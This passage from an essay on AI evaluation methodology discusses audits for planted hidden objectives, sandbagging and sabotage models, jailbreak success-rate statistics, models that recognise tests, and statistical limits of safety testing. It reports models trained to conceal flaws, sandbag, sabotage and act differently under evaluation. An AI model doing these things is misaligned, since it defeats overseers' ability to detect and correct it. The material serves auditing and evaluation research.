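Safety researchers now do something similar with whole models. They train a hidden flaw into a model and ask auditors who have not been told what it is to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), three of four teams found the model's hidden objective.

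Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because testing one model would reveal little about auditing in general. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was further trained not to confess it. An AI agent questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which uses another model to write varied passages of text for the audited model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. A tool meant to make the audited model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then reported faults they did not have.

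How the researchers planted the flaw mattered about as much as the auditor's tools. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded on 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which group is more like a future model with a flaw that arose by accident, so none of these percentages estimates how often an audit would find such a flaw.

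Newer methods have improved detection rates, though some are hard to compare. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench audits, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own best tool, only a point lower.

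In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a second model on a suspect model's answers to ordinary questions. The second model tended to pick up the hidden behaviour without fully learning to conceal it. An auditor given three of its answers could identify at least the topic of the behaviour in 78% of trials, compared with 38% for the original models. They also repeated the procedure starting from a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of AuditBench's 14 behaviours, the resulting second model falsely reported having the behaviour no more than 1.5% of the time when asked directly. For the other two, the rate was as high as 16.5%.

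False alarms matter because an auditor who calls every model flawed will find every planted flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) therefore included benign models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test. The red team prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, some with odd behaviors meant to look suspicious. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models, a detection rate of 50%, but they also flagged all three benign models. When they could train the models as part of the investigation, they classified two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

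It is better to fix the false-alarm rate first and then report the detection rate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) does this with a method that looks for unusual patterns in a model's answers. With a threshold that falsely flags 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 80% to 100% of models that underperformed on targeted items, depending on their instructions. It caught only 18% to 70% of those that underperformed uniformly, probably because they look much like ordinary weak models.

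A test's summary can also hide evidence that the test produced. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. The auditor, working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly, but the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had flagged individual acts of sabotage by the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour, hid them. Counting the worst transcripts would have been more useful here than averaging all of them.

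A planted flaw may also barely affect what a model does, much like an equivalent mutant, so an auditor who misses it may not be at fault. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses seven AuditBench models in its tests, selected by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with an unaltered model.

Kane and colleagues briefly train a small part of a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form learns it more readily than one that does not. The method distinguished all seven AuditBench models from an unaltered model. It also worked on a flaw nobody had planted, Qwen3.6's tendency to claim that it had run code when it had not. This is some evidence that the method's success with planted flaws carries over to natural ones. However, the auditor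 has to suspect the right sort of behaviour in advance, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Items chosen because a model failed them

A benchmark's designers can collect items that existing models get wrong, rather than plant faults. Dynabench, a platform that Facebook launched in 2020, asked people to write examples that would fool a particular model but not another person. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) followed this approach with questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

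The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants of each question and kept those that caused at least one failure among seven models. Four people attempted each original question, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded. After further checks, they had 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions in total.

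Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They also calculated how often a model would be right on all 16 tries at a family of four questions, with four tries per question. These five models averaged 86%. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, the figure would be about 61%. It is higher because failures cluster on particular questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 failed tries, while the other three questions accounted for 11 combined.

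An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception. That percentage depends partly on the exam's content, since 58% of the questions include a picture. The percentage of visual mistakes in ordinary use may differ.

The overall failure rate has the same limitation. Suppose designers try 10,000 easy questions on a panel of models and keep the 500 that cause a failure. A new model fails 4% of those 500, or 20 questions. If it gets all the discarded questions right, its failure rate on the original 10,000 is 0.2%. If it fails 1% of the discarded questions, the rate is 1.15%. We cannot tell from the result on the 500 which rate is correct, and neither rate describes everyday use unless the original 10,000 questions were representative of it. Kelly and colleagues say that their exam targets blind spots and is not a uniform sample of everyday questions.

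Selecting questions that models fail also exaggerates those models' failure rates. A model that fails a question on one try in ten has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four tries. If it does, its recorded failure rate on that question is at least 25%, although the true rate is still 10%. Counting only failures from new tries, preferably by other models, avoids this bias. *Humanity's First Exam* largely does this, because 16 of its 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The scores of those 16 models are therefore sound measurements of how they do on this set of questions.

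### Attack success rates

Red teams have the same problem more severely, because they keep searching until something fails. They often report an attack success rate, which people use to claim that one model is safer than another or that one jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) is more effective than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often do not support such conclusions.

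The attack success rate usually measures the share of goals achieved rather than the share of individual attempts that succeed. If an attacker asks for a phishing website 392 times and succeeds once, that counts as one success out of one. Chouldechova and colleagues found a study that reported a rate of 0.89 for its own method, which had 392 tries at each request, and 0.31 for a rival method, which had one. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

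They also repeated plain requests with no jailbreak. With 50 tries per request and a setting that makes responses more random, they succeeded on 83% of requests to a version of Llama 2, an older Meta model. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had succeeded on 88% of requests to the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the jailbreak's apparent power may have come from repetition.

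Even with equal numbers of tries, a test's requests have to be harmful for its count of failures to be accurate. One study's set of supposedly forbidden requests included asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the study's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

The judge's mistakes can also create a difference between equally safe systems. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is then

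TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems. If the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, the reported success rate will be 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. If it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second, the reported rate will be 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal that its errors caused the difference.

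*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found a similar effect in practice. It applied eight ways of judging harm to the same model outputs, and the choice of judge and cutoff changed the success rates and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. The experiment covered only two models and two attacks, but the reversal shows that the choice can matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in method changed what the numbers measured. It also gave no extra weight to a high success rate if the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

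Chouldechova and colleagues accept comparing two rates if both estimate the same well-defined quantity and measure it validly. Rates from different studies can meet these conditions, but comparing them requires details that many papers leave out. The argument does not apply to red teaming that only looks for examples, because one working attack is enough however many tries it took.

### Ninety failures and one defect

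One objection to counting failures is that they may all have the same cause. Test B's 90 expected failures might occur mostly because the assistant believes anyone who claims to be locked out of an account. Fixing that one weakness could remove nearly all of them, while test A's 6.3 expected failures might have six different causes.

One way to count failures is to group them by cause and count the groups, but someone has to decide how finely to divide them. The visual errors in *Humanity's First Exam* could count as one kind or several, since 31% of all wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% involved miscounting. Popper had the same difficulty with splitting observations into parts. A practical rule for developers is to group two failures together if the same repair fixes both, but then nobody can finish counting until the repairs are done. In the meantime,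 repeated failures still show how often a defect causes harm.

A failure count depends on the system as much as on the test. If the shop improved its assistant so that it failed on only 1% of dangerous requests, we would expect test B to find 3 failures instead of 90, even though its items hadn't changed. On the same 544 questions, with six tries at each, GPT-6.2 Astra failed about 70 times and the much smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite failed about 1,000 times. This dependence doesn't matter to a developer who wants to find and fix the faults in one system, but someone choosing between two tests should run both on the same systems, with the same number of items and the same grader. AuditBench lets researchers compare auditing tools this way because its 56 models, which have planted flaws, stay the same. However, the tool that finds the most of these flaws may not be the best at finding flaws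 that nobody planted.

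## What a test shows when it finds no failure

*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a software release check that passed for about two weeks although part of it never ran. The check tested a program that searches stored sensor readings for specified conditions. Two of its cases tested for false alarms, and eight tested whether the program's results were consistent. On the run that Jeon examines, nobody had set up one of the databases, so neither false-alarm case ran and only six of the consistency cases did. The rule for false alarms counted violations among the cases that had produced a result and passed if there were none. Since no false-alarm case had produced a result, the rule found no violations and passed. The only outward sign of trouble was that the check finished in 48 seconds, which seemed to be a good thing.

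Jeon fixed the check by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks a release just as a violation does. The repaired check also compares the number of cases that ran with the number that should have run. It failed on the next build because only six of the eight cases ran. The old check had passed with the same six for two weeks.

When a test counts failures, a count of zero may mean that the test could not detect any. Finding 90 failures would show the shop's staff that test B can detect them. If it finds none, the assistant may have handled all 300 messages correctly, or an expired password may have kept the messages from reaching it.

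The third verdict solves only part of the problem, because a case can run and still be almost incapable of finding a failure. Jeon's repaired check did not cover this. Later work on the same system found a detector that triggered by a margin of 0.000177 percentage points, and the check would not have distinguished it from a detector with a wide margin. To interpret a result of zero failures, we need to know how likely the test was to find a failure if one existed.

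### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls this severity. In her account, as Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, summarises it, a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would probably have detected a flaw if one existed. For a test T, a result x and a claim H, the severity is

SEV(T, x, H) = P(T gives a result that fits H less well than x does; H is false).

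The part after the semicolon is an assumption made for the calculation, and H does not need a probability. If x fits the claim and the severity is high, the result is good evidence for the claim. If the severity is low, the claim has passed a test that it would probably have passed even if it were false. Mayo thinks that passing a severe test is positive evidence for a theory, whereas Popper held that surviving tests gives us no reason to expect a theory to hold in future.

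Suppose that a test has n independent items and finds no failures, and that the claim is "the failure rate is below p". Any number of failures would fit this claim less well than none, so the severity is the probability of at least one failure if the true rate is p or higher. That probability is lowest when the rate is exactly p, so we use this worst case:

SEV = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The shop assistant fails on 30% of dangerous requests, so its chance of passing all three of test A's dangerous requests is 0.7³, or 34%. Its chance of passing all 300 of test B's is 0.7³⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10⁴⁷. The table gives the severity with which each claim would pass if a test found no failures on dangerous requests.

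| Claim about dangerous requests | Test A (3 items) | Test C (100 items) | Test B (300 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 30% | 66% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Failure rate below 10% | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Failure rate below 1% | 3% | 63% | 95% |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% | 26% |

The same clean result is therefore strong evidence for one claim and almost none for another. Test B has a severity of zero for any claim about routine requests, because it contains none and so could not have found a failure on them. Every test also has a severity close to zero for the claim "the assistant never fails on a dangerous request", since even a failure rate of one in a billion would make that claim false.

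These calculations require random sampling. A red team's members choose what to try, so the same calculations cannot show how likely the team was to find a flaw. Planting faults and counting how many the team finds gives a rough estimate.

### Objections to severity

Critics point out that "H is false" is often too indefinite to have a probability attached. The calculation can be done for "the failure rate is below 1%", because if that is false, the rate is 1% or more. But if "this model has no hidden goal" is false, the model could have any of countless goals and could hide them in many ways, some much easier to detect in an audit than others. The same problem arises in physics. How probable Eddington's eclipse measurements would have been if general relativity were false depends on which theory is true instead, and nobody may have thought of that theory yet.

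Mayo replies that scientists should test for one error at a time and claim only what each test has probed. The eclipse measurements tested how far starlight bends near the sun, so they supported a claim about that and not the whole of general relativity. An audit might similarly support the claim that a model has none of 14 specific hidden behaviours. This is a fair reply, but a developer usually wants a larger claim, such as that the model has no hidden behaviours at all, and the small claims add up to that only if the list of possible errors is complete.

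Bayesians object that severity does not take into account how probable the claim was to begin with. In Colin Howson's example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test for it is positive for everyone who has it and for 5% of those who do not. If a patient tests positive, the claim that they have the disease passes with a severity of 95%, because a healthy patient would have tested negative 95% of the time. But among 1,000 people, the test will be positive for about one who is ill and 50 who are healthy, so the patient has only about a 2% chance of being ill.

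Mayo answers that the 2% describes a person picked at random from everyone who tests positive, and does not measure how well the test has probed the claim about this patient. She gives the example of a student with excellent exam results who comes from a town where hardly anyone is ready for college. If the town's record determined the conclusion, the same results could count as evidence that this student is not ready and that a student from another town is.

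Howson is right about decisions. A doctor choosing a treatment needs the 2%, and a company that knew 999 in 1,000 of its models were dangerous would be foolish to release one after it passed a single test with a severity of 95%. But for a new kind of AI model, such a frequency is rarely known, and the starting probability comes mostly from the evaluator's opinion. Reporting the severity separately lets readers with different opinions use the same result.

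Many Bayesians also object that severity depends on results that did not occur. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, each of which fails on 1% of requests, and releases one that passes all 300 test items. The chance that at least one version will pass them all is 63%. For a Bayesian who judges each version separately, the clean run is as strong as evidence as it would be if the company had tested only that version. Mayo thinks the other 19 matter, because the procedure was likely to produce a clean run even though every version was flawed. A regulator should side with Mayo, since otherwise a company could get almost any model to pass by making enough attempts.

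### A test that has to earn a pass

Coston applies severity to algorithms that make predictions about people. Construct validity is the degree to which a test or algorithm measures what it is supposed to measure. One part of construct validity is discriminant validity, which requires that the test or algorithm not measure something else instead. For example, St George's Medical School in London withdrew an admissions algorithm that had learned, from past decisions, to screen out women and racial minorities.

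An admissions algorithm is supposed to predict whether an applicant would thrive, which nobody can observe directly. Evaluators use substitutes such as grades or employment after graduation. Coston calls these permissible proxies, and calls an outcome that the algorithm should not be predicting, such as gender, an impermissible proxy. The procedure compares the algorithm's expected loss, or average prediction error, on each:

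1. The evaluator adjusts the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison.
2. If the expected loss for gender is higher than the expected loss for every permissible proxy, the algorithm has discriminant validity with respect to gender.
3. If the loss for gender is equal to or lower than the loss for even one permissible proxy, it does not.
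4. The procedure must return "indiscriminant" with high probability whenever the third condition holds.

The last step makes the test severe. An algorithm with the flaw is unlikely to pass, so a pass is informative. The test also answers the complaint about vague alternatives, because Coston states exactly which flaw it is designed to detect. When there are too few data to tell, the verdict is usually "indiscriminant", whereas in Jeon's release check missing evidence led to a pass.

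In an admissions setting, the procedure established discriminant validity for gender but not for race. The result for race does not prove that the algorithm was predicting race, because the procedure can fail to establish discriminant validity even when the algorithm is valid. The result for gender shows only that the algorithm predicts the permitted outcomes better than it predicts gender, which could be true of an algorithm that still gives gender some weight. If the permitted outcomes are biased, an algorithm could also pass by reproducing that bias.

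### The rule of three

The severity formula can also tell us how low a failure rate a clean result supports. If we want a severity of 95%, we set 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.95 and solve for p:

1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If there are no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The approximation is poor for very small samples. For test A's three dangerous requests, it gives 100%. The exact bound is 63%, which is still too high to be of much use.

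The 95% means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would get through 300 trials without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. A Bayesian who starts by treating all failure rates as equally probable would get almost the same bound (0.99%), but could say that the rate has a 95% probability of being below it.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 items are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the model always passes or fails all ten versions of a question together, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound rises to almost 10%. The rule also assumes that the grader detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. Finally, the rule holds only if the tester fixes the number of trials in advance, or at least does not pick out a run without failures afterwards,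 and does not change the system between the test and its release.

The items must also be a random sample of the cases the claim is about, and the system must behave in the test as it would in use. Unlike most machines, AI models can break this last assumption, because they may recognise a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found signs in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice.

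### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Establishing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. For a rate below one in a million, the rule of three requires 3 million trials without a failure. For the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, it requires 3 billion hours without one, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years, and one failure would mean starting again with more hours to complete.

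Two papers made this argument about software in 1993. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA also argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and letting the versions vote on each output, doesn't shorten the testing. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Showing that the failures are independent enough requires observing how often the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

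The same problem affects AI safeguards. If a model fails to refuse 1% of dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 1%, we can multiply the rates and conclude that one request in 10,000 gets through only if the requests that get past the model are no more likely than others to get past the filter. A request written in an obscure code might get past both.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose that a system fails at some constant but unknown rate, and that an assessor begins with no idea what the rate is. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

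t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and only about a 1% chance of another 100,000. An assessor who is confident that the system will last a million hours must have got nearly all of that confidence from sources other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini considered other sources, such as a good development process and experience with similar products, and did not think this evidence could justify such extreme figures.

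Time limits chatbot testing less than aircraft testing, because a company can run millions of short conversations in parallel, but grading them accurately is difficult. If the grader wrongly reports a failure in one conversation in 10,000, a billion conversations will produce 100,000 false alarms, which people would have to check for real failures. The conversations also have to be representative, which a billion variations on a few thousand prompts would not be. A developer making claims about catastrophic behaviour will therefore nearly always need evidence besides a clean test, such as limits on what the system can do.

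### Estimating what the test has not seen

A test that found no failures may still contain information about how much it missed. During the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

The reason is that each observation, when removed from the sample, can stand in for the next one. Its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, which is true of f₁ of the n observations. If the shop's staff sort test A's 300 messages by topic and find 12 topics that occur only once, they can estimate that 12/300, or 4%, of future messages will be on topics that the test did not include.

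When a test finds no failures, applying the formula directly to failures does not work. No kind of failure has been seen exactly once, so the estimate is zero, however small the test was. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) addresses this problem for fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks for crashes. It treats testing as a search for new species, where a species might be a part of the program's code that an input causes to run. If a million inputs have reached 20 parts of the code exactly once each, the chance that the next input will reach new code is at most about 20 in a million. If an input can reveal a remaining bug only by reaching new code, the chance that the next input will reveal one is no higher than that.

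That last condition is the weak point. Code that has already run thousands of times can still contain a bug that appears only when a number is negative. Many modern fuzzers also concentrate on inputs similar to those that recently found something new, so their sampling changes during the run. Böhme and colleagues showed in 2021 that this biases the usual estimates. The estimate is also about the fuzzer's next input, which may be nothing like an attacker's.

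The method is harder to use on language models, because conversations do not come sorted into species. If the shop's staff count every differently worded message as its own kind, nearly all kinds occur once and the estimate is close to 100%, but if they use three broad kinds, it is probably zero. Popper's difficulty with dividing up outcomes applies here too, and the estimate is useful only if the division is related to where failures occur.

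### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach replaces the yes-or-no result on each item with a probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues study a query's "elicitation probability", the probability that the model will respond to it with a particular bad behaviour. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query with a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions can produce none in a thousand tries. A tester can calculate the probability of a specific piece of text directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or part of a word, but has to estimate the probability of a broader kind of behaviour from repeated samples.

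Jones and colleagues then apply extreme value theory to the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The researchers plot how rare a query is against −ln(−ln p), where p is its elicitation probability. If the extreme end of this plot is a straight line, they can extend it to much larger numbers of queries.

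For a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁹ and the highest is 10⁻⁶. Going from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. On a straight line, the same thing happens with every further factor of ten:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
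| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures, yet the forecast is that a million queries will include at least one that produces the behaviour fairly often. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts succeeded for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power.

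These forecasts depend on the line staying straight beyond the data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests possible improvements, including testing the fit of each forecast, checking whether the test queries capture the extremes and adding estimates of uncertainty. The method also needs test queries that resemble future ones, and the paper suggests taking them from past usage or a small trial release. The forecasts would not account for a jailbreak that someone invents next year. Searching directly for bad queries could find some such jailbreaks, but it would not show how often users would come across them. The paper also proposes tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, which seems especially practical because a developer could see it rising before the first failure.

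### The biology threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

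In its September 2026 system card for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines CB-2 as the point at which a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a novel weapon. The claim that Anthropic's models are below this threshold was already becoming harder to support in June, when Anthropic said its judgement was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

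Much of the evidence comes from people working with the model. For Mythos 5.1, experts developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rated its contribution from 0 to 4. A 3 meant it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists rated the model 3, and the third rated it 0. No expert in these exercises had yet given any model a 4.

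The severity of this test depends on how often a model that had crossed the threshold would get a 4. If each expert would recognise such a model half the time, three independent experts would all miss it 12.5% of the time. If each would recognise it one time in five, they would all miss it 51% of the time. The chemists' disagreement about a single model suggests that recognition is far from certain. Evaluators could measure the recognition rate by having world-leading human specialists answer through the same chat window, without telling the raters, and counting how many 4s they get.

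In another exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in language models, used Mythos 5.1 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the plans of specialists in plant disease from those of general microbiologists. Anthropic and its partner concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, but the graders may instead have missed a remaining gap. Having both kinds of biologist do the task without the model would help separate these explanations.

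*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the newer model's system card. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how novel its ideas were.

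Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above. Without an answer, no test result would clearly falsify the claim that the model is below CB-2. Anthropic states such numbers for some tests relevant to CB-1, the lower threshold, which concerns known weapons. For example, it treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. A number for CB-2 would be harder to choose, since that threshold concerns replacing a person over a whole project, but Anthropic could at least say in advance which ratings would change its mind.

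Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened, but thinks it unlikely that such a small improvement had crossed the line. That second judgement relies on the trend across models as well as on the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reasoned similarly about Mythos 5's ability to automate research. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked consistent with a roughly steady trend. As Littlewood and Strigini found with software, most of the confidence comes from outside the test. A trend is reasonable evidence about the next small improvement, but it is weakest as evidence against a sudden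 jump.

Anthropic does not rely entirely on a yes-or-no verdict. It says it is hard to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, but it applies the CB-1 protections anyway. It also restricted access to the model's more advanced biology abilities, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. In effect, the company treats some uncertain results as failures, as Jeon's repaired release check does.

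## Judging a test by the cases it covers

The shop's test B contains only dangerous requests, so even a run with no failures would give no evidence about the other 99% of messages. Coverage measures compare a test's items with the target domain, so they can reveal such a gap before anyone runs the test. But people use "coverage" to mean at least three things, and a test can score well on one and badly on another.

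The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the domain into categories and calculate the share with at least one test item. The result doesn't depend on how many more items a category has or how common it is in real use.

Another measure is the share of real use that the test represents. Let uᵢ be the share of real use that falls in category i, and tᵢ the share of the test's items in that category. A simple way to compare them is to add up the smaller of the two shares in every category:

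overlap = Σ min(uᵢ, tᵢ).

The overlap is 100% if the test has the same mix as real use, and zero if they have no category in common.

To choose items by random sampling, the designers need a list of the cases in the domain, or a record such as a log of customers' messages, and a procedure that gives every case a known chance of selection. This protects against differences between cases that nobody thought of. If 2% of the shop's customers write in Welsh, a random sample of 300 messages will contain about six in Welsh, even if the staff have no category for language.

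| Test | Kinds of request touched | Overlap with real use | Expected failure rate on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 100% | 2.1% |
| B | 1 of 3 | 1% | 30% |
| C | 3 of 3 | 43% | 13.7% |

Tests A and C both include every kind of request, but C's overlap is only 43.3% (33.3% + 9% + 1%), because two thirds of its items are of kinds that make up a tenth of the traffic. C's raw failure rate is more than six times the true rate of 2.1%. The staff can correct this by weighting the failure rate for each kind of request by its share of the traffic. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.94 percentage points, against 0.80 for test A, so C measures the overall rate almost as precisely as A and includes 100 dangerous requests instead of three. The correction works because the staff picked items at random within each kind. Weighting can't correct test B, because it has no routine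 or unusual requests.

### Content validity

Schools have the same problem, because an exam cannot cover everything in a year's course. Exam boards often start from a blueprint, a grid with topics down one side and, along the other, skills such as recalling a fact or explaining a cause. Each cell contains the number of marks for that combination. The blueprint is meant to give the exam content validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of content validity to AI benchmarks, whose tasks should represent all the important aspects of the ability they measure.

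People who know the subject usually judge content validity by comparing the questions with the blueprint. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a way to put a number on such judgements. Each of N experts says whether an item is essential, and if n of them say that it is, the item's content validity ratio is

(n − N/2) / (N/2).

The content validity ratio is 1 if all the experts call an item essential, 0.6 if eight out of ten do, and 0 if half do. It measures only whether each item is relevant. Every question in an arithmetic exam could score 1 even if the exam tested only addition, so someone still has to check whether the questions together cover the subject.

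A few questions per topic can be enough for a school exam because pupils tend to learn related things together. A pupil who can work out 47 × 6 can probably work out 58 × 7. This assumption is less safe for an AI model. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how it does with larger numbers.

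### How designers choose their items

The best-known early attempt to plan the coverage of language model tests was *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), which Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022. They laid out a grid of tasks, types of text and languages, chose 16 core scenarios from it, and scored models on seven criteria, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity. By their count, developers had previously tested the average model on 17.9% of these scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%. Both figures are the share of the 16 chosen scenarios on which a model was tested at all, so the 96% does not describe the rest of the grid. The researchers sensibly also published a list of what they had left out.

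Few designers choose items at random. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items, and 7.0% used it for all of them. More than half (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers define a range of tasks and deliberately pick items from it.

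Others used convenience samples, which are data that were easy to get. The review gives the share of these benchmarks as 27.0% in its recommendations, but in its results it reports that 12.3% used only convenience samples and another 27.0% used them in part, which would total 39.3%. All these percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More statistics would not fix a convenience sample, though, because a confidence interval accounts for random variation in which questions were drawn, but not for the bias from taking them all from one website.

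A benchmark's name can also hide gaps in how it covers a skill. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for about 70,000 items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user describes a need in ordinary words, and a language model writes a few sample questions that would test it. The tool then finds the benchmark items closest to them in meaning, and an AI judge decides which are relevant. For writing functions in Python, the judge rated 86.7% of the retrieved items relevant, compared with 74.1% for C++, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. A company that programs in Go would therefore learn little from a high average score for "coding".

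These figures are shares of the items the tool found, not of all 70,000, so they also depend on how well the tool searched and how strict the judge was. A simpler keyword search showed the same trends. Ten human practitioners gave average ratings close to the judge's for most kinds of search, but agreed with it only weakly or moderately about which searches had gone best. The gap between Python and Go is large enough to take seriously, but the one between Java and JavaScript (34.6%) may not be.

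### Comparing benchmarks with paid work

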